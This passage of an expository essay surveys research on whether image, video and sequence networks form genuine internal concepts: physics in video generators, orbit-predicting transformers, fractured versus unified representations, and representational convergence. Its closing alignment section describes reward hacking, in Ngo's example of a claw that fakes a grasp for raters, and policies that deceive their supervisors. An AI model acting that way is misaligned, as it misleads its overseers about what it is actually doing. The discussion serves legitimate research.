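The glass sphere is harder to explain by prompt rewriting, because a rewritten prompt can mention that the view through the glass is upside down but can't specify where every part of the room should appear as the sphere rolls. Veo 3 also solved 78 per cent of small mazes in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 14 per cent for its predecessor, Veo 2. Its mistakes on other tasks were sometimes systematic. It did worse than random guessing when it had to complete an analogy by reflecting or rotating an object. Wiedemer and colleagues argue that such scores are only lower bounds,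 because another prompt or starting picture might reveal an ability that the test missed.

### Measuring gravity in a generated video

A generated fall can look plausible without being physically correct. In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether motion changes by the right amount when a prompt specifies the gravity, the friction or an object's starting speed. They simulated 20 kinds of everyday event, such as a book sliding along a table into a can, and asked ten video models to continue from the first frame. They then ran the simulator with many values of gravity to find the one that best matched the generated motion.

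This works only if the other conditions stay fixed. A sliding object slows down at the rate $\mu g$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is gravity. If it slows by 2 metres per second every second, gravity could be 10 m/s² with a friction coefficient of 0.2, or 5 m/s² with a coefficient of 0.4. Li and colleagues therefore kept friction at its specified value when they estimated gravity. When they tested the procedure on physically correct videos, its gravity estimate had an error of 3.6 per cent. Even the best model's errors were more than ten times those measured on the correct videos.

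When one of the best models, MiniMax-H3, was prompted for the Moon's gravity of 1.62 metres per second squared, the objects in its video moved as they would at 11.8, which is stronger than Earth's gravity. An object dropped from one metre would land in 0.4 seconds at 11.8, compared with 1.1 seconds on the Moon. Within a given kind of event, the gravity in all ten models' videos had little relation to the gravity in the prompt. The correlation was between −0.13 and 0.16 for every model, compared with 0.77 for the correct videos.

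Li and colleagues also made pairs of tests in which a small change reverses the outcome. In one pair, a fast book tips a can onto a shelf and a slower book leaves it on the table. A model passes only if it gets both outcomes right. A model that always showed the same outcome would score zero, and one that picked outcomes at random would score about 25 per cent. The best model, a version of Wan 2.2, scored 31 or 42 per cent depending on the style of the prompt. MiniMax-H3 scored 23 and 19 per cent, although it was right about two-thirds of the time on single videos close to the point where the outcome changes. Some of the prompts even described the expected outcome.

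The automatic judgements of events agreed with human ones in 79 per cent of the cases that people could also judge, so some correct videos may have been counted as failures. But errors of that size can't explain the near-zero correlations with gravity.

When Li and colleagues trained a model further on their simulated videos, it made fewer errors, even on kinds of events that the new videos left out. Its earlier errors may therefore have come more from a lack of examples linking stated numbers to visible motion than from an inability to learn that link.

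*Principia* (2026) compares objects within a single video, so it doesn't need exact numbers. In one example, springs push two blocks of different mass, and both travel about the same distance. In another, a solid and a hollow cylinder roll down a slope, and the solid one correctly arrives first. But the same set of examples includes colliding blocks that move implausibly. A model can thus get one consequence of mechanics right without having the laws that produce the others. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes video models in general as capturing regularities that accompany physical behaviour, without enforcing the laws.

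If a video generator lacks the law of motion, supplying the motion from outside should help. In *Video-Coder* (2026), a language model writes a program for Blender, a 3D animation tool, which computes how plain white shapes move. A video generator then turns this draft into a realistic scene. With this help, MiniMax-H3's average score for physical plausibility on the benchmark VBench-2.0 rose by 24 points to 78 per cent. The video generator still benefited greatly from a separate rendering engine, five years after OpenAI compared DALL-E to one.

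### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Kepler predicted the planets' positions by fitting ellipses to their paths. Newton explained the ellipses by gravity, which also accounts for tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that has learned to predict orbits is more like Kepler or Newton. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the coordinates of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions.

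Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. A network that already relied on this law should need few examples to learn to report the force. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further on examples of the correct force, and its answers were still poor. They then used a program that searches for a formula to fit the answers. For five different samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas, three of which didn't include the distance at all. One was $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$.

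The five strange formulas mainly reflect how inconsistent the network's predictions were, because a program that has to fit a formula to poor predictions will produce something strange. They are not evidence that the network had five strange laws inside it. The method itself works, since the same program found Newton's law when Vafa and colleagues applied it to a model that had received the true masses, positions and speeds.

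They also devised a general test. They define a world model by a function $\phi$ that assigns a state to every input. In Othello, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board. If two lists of moves lead to the same board, a network that thinks in terms of boards should treat them alike when it learns any new task about the board. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained networks on many small invented tasks $D$ and measured

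$$\text{R-IB}=\Pr\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\;\big|\;\phi(x)=\phi(x')\big)$$

where $\hat m_D(x)$ is the network's answer for input $x$ after training on task $D$. A transformer that had learned from 20 million Othello games scored 0.70, and so did one that had learned from none. When they trained a network to report the board, it often got the board wrong but in a way that left the list of legal moves correct. The interventions on Othello-GPT showed that a network can use a board state to choose moves. Vafa and colleagues' result is compatible with that, but it suggests that the state may be only as detailed as the original task requires, and of limited use for anything else.

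*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure with orbits to how the network received its input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. At the start of training, the network had no information about which bins were close together, and it learned only a rough map of them. A circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud on this map. Without accurate positions, the network couldn't compute the accurate distances it needed to calculate the force.

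Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers plain coordinates, added some noise in training to make them robust, and varied how many past positions a network could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, they recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). The number of available positions thus determined whether the same design came closer to Kepler's description of orbits by their shape or Newton's description by force.

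A little arithmetic explains why. If $r_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$, $\Delta t$ is the time between steps and $a(r_t)$ is the acceleration due to gravity, then

$$r_{t+1}\approx 2r_t-r_{t-1}+a(r_t)\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the rest comes from gravity. A network that accurately predicts the next position from only two earlier ones practically has to compute the acceleration. With 100 positions, it can instead fit a curve and extend it. Liu and colleagues only read these quantities from the activations and didn't alter them, but the arithmetic makes it likely that the network with two positions used the force.

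The networks with the longer context also made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two. Selecting the most accurate network would therefore have favoured Kepler's ellipses over Newton's forces. A video generator that receives many frames at once can use similar shortcuts, and training that rewards only accurate frames does little to discourage them.

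## Whether good output implies good internal concepts

The predictions of Liu and colleagues' transformers didn't show whether a network was closer to fitting the shape of an orbit, as Kepler did, or to calculating forces, as Newton did. Similarly, good Impressionist pictures don't show whether a network has a single concept of Impressionism or many narrow mechanisms, since either could produce equally convincing scenes.

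*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues against "representational optimism", the belief that better performance implies better internal representations. The argument, revised in October 2026, relies mainly on two networks that draw the same skull.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

The networks are far simpler than an image generator. Each one turns a position into a colour:

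$$(x,\,y,\,d,\,1)\;\longmapsto\;(h,\,s,\,v)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are a pixel's coordinates, $d$ depends on its distance from the centre, and the outputs are hue, saturation and brightness. A program makes the picture by running the network once for every pixel. The network takes no prompt or random noise, so each network can produce only one picture.

The network is simple enough that everything it does can be inspected. Each neuron produces one number for every position, so plotting those numbers shows the neuron's entire behaviour. Nobody can do this for a neuron in Stable Diffusion, because its activation depends on the prompt, the noise and the denoising step.

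The first skull comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents. The program then combined and slightly altered the parents' networks to make the next generation. Users could publish a picture for others to breed further. The networks started small and occasionally gained a neuron or a connection.

For the second skull, Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the weights in small steps. It got stuck on the bred network's irregular wiring, so they first rewrote that network in ordinary layers that perform the same computation. They then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it for 100,000 steps to reproduce the bred skull. The two pictures look identical, and the two layered networks differ only in their weights.

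In the bred network, the left and right halves of the neuron plots match from the early layers on, and different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, most neuron plots show irregular patches, and the two halves match only in the final output.

Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time. In the bred network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes the skull wink, and the image still looks like a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorts the image and ruins its symmetry. The researchers chose the printed examples to show both networks at their best, and published the rest. Images of a butterfly and an apple gave similar results. One weight in the bred apple network swings the stem from side to side, while weights that resize the apple in the trained network also alter its stem.

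A small invented example shows how identical pictures can come from such different networks. Let $b$ be a narrow, symmetrical bump that is zero except close to 0, and let the skull's eyes lie 0.3 to either side of the middle. Two formulas for their darkness are

$$a\,b(|x|-0.3)\qquad\text{and}\qquad a_1\,b(x-0.3)+a_2\,b(x+0.3)$$

If $a$, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are all 1, both formulas draw the same eyes. Raising $a$ to 1.2 darkens both eyes, but raising $a_1$ to 1.2 darkens only the right one. The first formula makes the eyes match by using one number for both, while in the second they match only because two separate numbers happen to be equal.

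Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured if a network uses separate mechanisms for things that one mechanism could handle, and entangled if mechanisms for unrelated things interfere with each other. The trained skull has both faults, so its representation is a *fractured entangled representation*. The bred skull comes close to a *unified factored representation*, in which each regularity occurs once and different features have separate controls.

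They suspect that the order of discovery explains much of the difference. Symmetry appeared among the bred skull's ancestors long before anything like a skull did, so later changes built on it. Gradient descent instead optimized directly for the target image. The breeding algorithm alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, because in an earlier study by Woolley and Stanley it produced larger and apparently messier networks when it had to reproduce a Picbreeder image without human guidance.

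### One Impressionism or many?

A generator with a fractured representation of Impressionism would have separate mechanisms for Impressionist gardens and Impressionist portraits, and might have none that worked for a subject the Impressionists never painted, such as a motorway junction. If the representation were also entangled, strengthening the style might add objects common in Impressionist paintings, such as parasols.

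A user who asks only for gardens and portraits couldn't distinguish this generator from one with a unified representation. To test for the difference, an experimenter could train the generator further on Impressionist gardens with much longer brushstrokes, then ask it for Impressionist portraits. If the strokes in the portraits also became longer, the two subjects would seem to share a mechanism. The test would need ordinary portraits as a control, because the training might have lengthened every stroke the generator makes.

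Finding a style in many layers doesn't show that the network's representation of it is fractured. Zarei and colleagues had to change the prompt in about twelve blocks to remove Van Gogh's style, but a single mechanism can span twelve blocks if the network uses it for all his subjects. Two separate mechanisms could also be in the same block.

Some evidence suggests that real generators use shared resources. Tinaz and colleagues' cartoon feature worked on hundreds of different prompts. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) reports a more general measurement on SDXL, using 24 prompts about animals, art styles, foods and accessories. For each prompt, it measures how the network's average activations change from those it produces without a prompt. The changes for two concepts of the same category had a cosine similarity of 0.41 to 0.47, compared with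 0.27 to 0.33 for concepts of different categories, such as an animal and an art style.

SDXL therefore separates these categories to some degree. Completely separate directions would have a similarity of 0 between categories, but some of the remaining similarity may come from having any prompt at all. The measurement also captures entanglement rather than fracture. A test for fracture would have to compare how "Impressionism" changes a dog with how it changes a bridge.

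### How far the skull result extends

One objection is that each of these networks draws only one picture, so it gains nothing from a general concept of skulls. Kumar and colleagues reply that the picture stands for the whole behaviour of a large model, with each pixel as one input and its colour as the output. On this analogy, the skull's symmetry is a regularity that holds across thousands of inputs, and the network trained by gradient descent still doesn't use it.

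This reply is only partly convincing, because the training included every pixel of the target. The network could learn the left and right halves separately without making a mistake. An image generator has much more to gain from sharing representations, because it has to handle combinations that its training pictures don't include and its weights can't hold copies of all those pictures. Kumar and colleagues grant that training on many skulls might produce a unified representation, and they suggest that experiment but haven't run it. They expect fracture to persist wherever data are scarce, which for style would mean obscure artists and unusual combinations.

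Another objection is that the plots show individual neurons, but a feature can be a direction across several neurons. An orderly network can therefore look messy when plotted one neuron at a time. Suppose one neuron's plot is $s+t$ and another's is $s-t$, where $s$ is a symmetrical pattern and $t$ is not. Both plots look lopsided, but their average is $s$.

To check whether the trained network had a hidden set of tidy features, Kumar and colleagues recombined its neurons with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. The new plots were slightly tidier, but still much less tidy than the bred network's. They then changed the weights in random directions instead of one at a time. The bred network's skull still changed in coherent ways, while the trained network's still lost its shape. This second test doesn't rule out hidden tidy features, because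 a random direction would probably miss them, but it does show that the two networks respond differently to the same kind of change.

Fracture also doesn't seem inevitable with gradient descent. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the wiring of a bred network, gave its adjustable weights new random values and trained it again. Many of its neurons then showed partly symmetrical patterns. In another experiment, they started from an ordinary trained network and repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others. This reduced the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its neurons more orderly.

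Researchers scored pruned networks by changing each remaining weight in turn and asking a vision-language model whether the picture still showed a skull. Networks pruned by three standard methods scored 0, while networks pruned to the same size by the researchers' own method scored above 0, with the highest score at a particular number of layers. The score therefore depended more on which connections remained than on how many.

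Two of the skull study's four authors have since worked on a remedy. In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues train a second network to compress the first network's activations, and reward the first when they compress well. Regular patterns compress better than irregular ones. With this reward, gradient descent produced a butterfly-drawing network whose neurons respected the butterfly's symmetry much better. The reward also helped a small transformer learn division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. The transformer needed about a twelfth as many training steps to solve problems it hadn't trained on.

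Sheppard and colleagues have some evidence that tidier representations help a network generalise, which the skull comparison didn't directly test. But rewarding compression could also help in other ways, and a small arithmetic task is very different from painting.

The evidence that large models have fractured representations is less direct. GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but in all three attempts it got 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. Kumar and colleagues infer that it used different procedures for stationery and poultry. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. They take this as a sign that it had no general procedure for adding a thumb.

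Such failures have other explanations. The ape may reflect only a weak link between the prompt and an ability the model already has, as with the missing small blue circles in Park and colleagues' study. Kumar and colleagues treat successes as equally ambiguous. GPT-4 gets the poultry question right, but they say it may have unified its arithmetic or just covered more cases. If failures count as evidence of fracture but successes don't count against it, outputs can't settle whether a model's concepts are fractured.

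Evidence from inside a network is more useful than its output. Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis of Othello-GPT, which tracks the state of a game board. One of its rules applies to a single situation: if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to the opponent. A person would use the same rule for every line of pieces on the board. So Othello-GPT can have a usable representation of the board and still compute it with many narrow rules. An image generator could likewise have one direction for Impressionism in its activations but compute it with different mechanisms for different subjects.

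### A transformer that separates five hidden processes

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, found much tidier results in a setting where they could calculate in advance what a tidy representation would look like. They wrote five small random processes that run side by side. At each step, three of the processes each produce one of 3 symbols and the other two each produce one of 4, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations. Each combination has its own token, with nothing in the token to indicate that it stands for five symbols. A transformer learned to predict the next token.

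To predict well, the transformer has to keep track of each process's hidden state. The relevant information about one process takes three numbers with a fixed total, so two of them are free to vary. A network could track every combination of states together, or track each process separately:

$$3^5-1=242\ \text{dimensions}\qquad\text{or}\qquad 5\times(3-1)=10\ \text{dimensions}$$

Training reduced the number of dimensions needed to account for 95 per cent of the variation in the activations from about 100 to 11. By the same measure, a separate representation would need 10 dimensions and a joint one 135. The main experiments used a network with only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint representation, but networks with 480 gave similar results. The five processes also ended up in nearly perpendicular parts of the activation space.

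Shai and colleagues then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. This made information about one process relevant to the others, so keeping the processes completely separate became a disadvantage. The networks still reached about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With little noise they stayed near 10, and with more noise they slowly added dimensions and their predictions improved.

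They conclude that their results give reason for representational optimism. The work is good evidence against the idea that gradient descent always entangles what it learns. If the result extends to image generators, a network might separate style from subject early in training and only later learn that Van Gogh's name tends to come with cypresses. Nobody has shown this for style, though, and the data in the experiment consisted of a few separate parts.

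The result from Shai and colleagues is weaker evidence against fracture, because counting dimensions doesn't reveal duplicates. If a network stores the same number $y$ twice, as in Jiang's example $h=(y,y)$, its activations still vary along only one line. The skull experiment is about whether one mechanism produces both halves of a picture, while Shai and colleagues measured whether different kinds of information stay separate. A generator could keep style separate from subject in its activations and still have several mechanisms for the same style.

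### Do different networks arrive at the same concepts?

Optimists also have an argument that doesn't depend on the details of any one network. If networks with different designs and training data end up with similar representations, those representations probably reflect something about the world. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed this idea, called the platonic representation hypothesis, in 2024. As Rusnak (2025) recounts in *Representing Beauty*, they argue that networks become more alike as they improve because they are all approaching the same statistical description of reality.

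One reason to expect good output to imply good internal concepts is that hard tasks have fewer solutions than easy ones, which Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins call the contravariance principle. This suggests an answer to the skull experiment. Drawing one skull is an easy task that networks can do with many different internal structures, most of them messy, but far fewer networks can paint any subject in any of hundreds of styles. The principle doesn't guarantee that the internal structures of those networks are tidy.

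Rusnak tested whether convergence depends on how attractive pictures are. He compared the embeddings of photographs rated for aesthetic quality in DINOv2, which was trained on pictures alone, with those in several versions of CLIP, which was trained on pictures and captions. For each photograph, he measured the proportion of nearest neighbours shared by the two networks. For example, if three of the five nearest neighbours are the same in both, the overlap is 0.6. The overlap was greater for aesthetic photographs than for unaesthetic or ambiguous ones.

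Rusnak concludes that beauty has a partly objective basis. A simpler explanation is that attractive photographs follow shared conventions, such as a clear subject against a plain background, which would make them easier for any network to arrange. Training data may also contain more of them, since people tend to put their better pictures online, as Rusnak points out. Either way, the networks may have learned the same human habits of taking and choosing pictures. That would still be a kind of shared concept, but the result is about beauty in image-recognition networks and doesn't show that image generators share a concept of Impressionism.

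The natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth proposed, explains why such agreement might occur. It combines three claims:

1. For most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it.
2. People's everyday concepts are summaries of this kind.
3. A wide variety of minds and machines learn approximately the same summaries.

McDougall (2021), in *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, gives the example of an astronomer who treats a star as a single point with a mass. The star consists of an enormous number of particles, but its mass and position are enough to predict the path of a distant planet. If $X$ is the full state of the star and $f(X)$ is the summary, then for anything far away, $Y$,

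$$P(Y\mid X)\approx P(Y\mid f(X))$$

Style fits this pattern quite well. The general length and colour of the brushstrokes in one corner of a Monet help predict the opposite corner, while the exact position of a single stroke barely does. A network that has to restore a noisy painting would benefit from summarising these general features, even if nobody had named the style. This supports the idea that networks form a concept of style as a shared look. It gives less support to the idea that they form Branwen's historical concept of style, because a network may not need to know how pictures are related by influence and rivalry in order to restore any of them.

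The second and third claims are much more doubtful than the first. A commenter on Wentworth's post *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) objected that even people, whose brains are nearly identical, form different abstractions in different cultures and academic fields. McDougall mentions Polynesian sailors, whose concepts of navigation would be hard for a modern sailor to follow. He replies that there may be a limited set of useful abstractions, and that cultures choose among them according to their tools and aims. That weaker hypothesis is easier to believe, but it gives us less reason to expect a network to learn the concept we have in mind.

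The choice of concepts also depends on a system's input. *Abstractions are not Natural* imagines two otherwise identical systems, one with a colour camera and one with a black-and-white camera. If only the first formed a concept of blue, few people would count this against the hypothesis, since the second never had the information. Differences in input also weaken some of the evidence for the hypothesis. McDougall cites CLIP's neurons, such as the one for Spider-Man, but people wrote the captions CLIP learned from, so human categories were already in its data. Image generators learn from similar captions. Agreement with human concepts would be stronger evidence in a network trained only on pictures.

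### Similar representations, different computations

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested in language models whether similar representations mean similar reasoning. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions to 16 models from eight families, and compared the activations of 14 of them pair by pair. Their main measure was centred kernel alignment:

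$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{T}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{T}X\|_F\,\|Y^{T}Y\|_F}$$

Each row of $X$ contains one model's activations for a problem, and $Y$ contains the other model's. If each model had only one neuron, this would be the square of the correlation between the two neurons, so a correlation of 0.9 would give 0.81. Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly.

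| Activations compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Layers before the dividing point | 0.875 |
| Layers after it | 0.274 |
| Problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved | 0.897 |
| Problems that at least 10 of them solved | 0.830 |
| Trained models | 0.612 |
| The same designs with random weights | 0.864 |

Usama and Chang infer that the models take in a problem in similar ways and then reason about it differently. The models were also more alike on problems they mostly failed, which is surprising if similarity comes from representing reality correctly. Mathematics was the exception, with a similarity of 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic can be done correctly in only a few ways, so the models that succeed have to resemble each other. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, but it agrees with the contravariance principle.

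The comparison with random weights is the most damaging to the platonic hypothesis. If untrained networks are already more alike than trained ones, a high similarity may come from a shared design rather than from anything the networks learned about the world. Rusnak's result is less vulnerable to this problem because he compared two sets of pictures in the same networks. But untrained networks might also represent attractive photographs more similarly, and running his test on untrained networks would be an easy way to check.

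The claim about different reasoning needs more caution, because some of the difference in the late layers may come from the models' different vocabularies. The last layers of a language model prepare its next token, which is drawn from its vocabulary. In the very first layer, where the vocabularies also differ, the similarity was 0.000 before any reasoning had begun.

Usama and Chang also trained a probe on one model to predict whether that model's answers were right, then applied it to another model. It was accurate 66 per cent of the time, against 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information the probe relied on changed only 1.5 per cent of the answers in one test and 5.5 per cent in another. They conclude that the models share this information but hardly use it. Because the probe barely beat guessing, it may have missed the information that matters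 to the answers, but the result illustrates how shared information can fail Harding's test of use.

Image generators can differ internally in a similar way. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) describes inserting the representation of one picture into a single layer of a diffusion model while the model generates another picture. Each layer controls only part of the result, whereas in some older generators a single latent vector determines the whole picture. The paper concludes that networks may arrange similar components in fundamentally different ways. A method for finding or removing a style in one generator could therefore fail in another, even if both can distinguish Impressionism from Cubism.

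### Why alignment researchers care

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as people intend, which is difficult partly because nobody can write down everything people value. If networks form human concepts without anyone specifying them, a network that has learned enough about people might already contain a concept of what they value. Researchers could then find that concept and train another system to act on it, instead of writing out the values themselves. This idea is called "alignment by default".

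McDougall reports that Wentworth thought it about 70 per cent likely that a broad class of systems trained to make predictions would contain a simple representation of human values. But even if they did, Wentworth gave the shortcut only a 10 to 20 per cent chance of working. One likely problem is that a network good enough to represent what people value could also represent what people say they value. If training relies on people's ratings, it would favour the second concept, which predicts those ratings better. Similarly, an image generator could rely on either Van Gogh's style or whatever people tend to label "Van Gogh".

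Fractured representations could also limit the effect of editing a model's internals. Suppose researchers found a direction for honesty in a model's answers to medical questions and strengthened it. If the model had a separate mechanism for honesty about money, the change might do nothing there, just as raising $a_1$ leaves the skull's left eye unchanged. Thomas (2025) argues more generally in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* that systems can match on everything we observe and still respond differently when someone edits their internal parts. His argument is theoretical, but the skull networks are a concrete example.

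Even a system with a perfectly unified concept of human values wouldn't necessarily act on it. A swindler, for example, needs an accurate idea of what his victims value to cheat them. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (Ngo, 2022) defines what it means for a policy, the network that chooses an AI agent's actions, to pursue goals rather than follow heuristics. A policy follows heuristics if it goes straight from representing its situation to representing an action. It pursues goals if it also represents the possible outcomes of its actions and chooses among them by their value. Its goals are the outcomes it consistently represents as having high value.

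On this definition, a system can represent an outcome in great detail without having it as a goal. Ngo also separates a policy's goals from the reward that researchers use to train it. In one of his examples, people rated a simulated claw on how well it grasped a ball. The policy learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, which looked like a grasp and earned a high rating. A better concept of grasping wouldn't have helped, because people rewarded the appearance of a grasp.

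In 2022, Ngo expected that most policies of the time followed heuristics and that more capable ones would increasingly represent outcomes. He also expected capable policies to represent how people evaluate them, because this helps them earn reward. Good concepts can therefore make a misaligned system more dangerous, because a policy can deceive its supervisors better if it accurately represents what they value and what they can check. McDougall notes that natural abstractions might make deception more likely, because a system has to represent the intended goal well before it can pretend to pursue it.

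In an image generator, the prompt largely determines which concept guides the picture. A generator asked for a Van Gogh may also represent Hokusai's style without using it. An agent that acts over long periods has no prompt for each decision, so finding a concept of human values in it would not show that the concept determines what it does. To test that, researchers would have to change the concept and see whether the agent's choices change with it, including when nobody is rating those choices.
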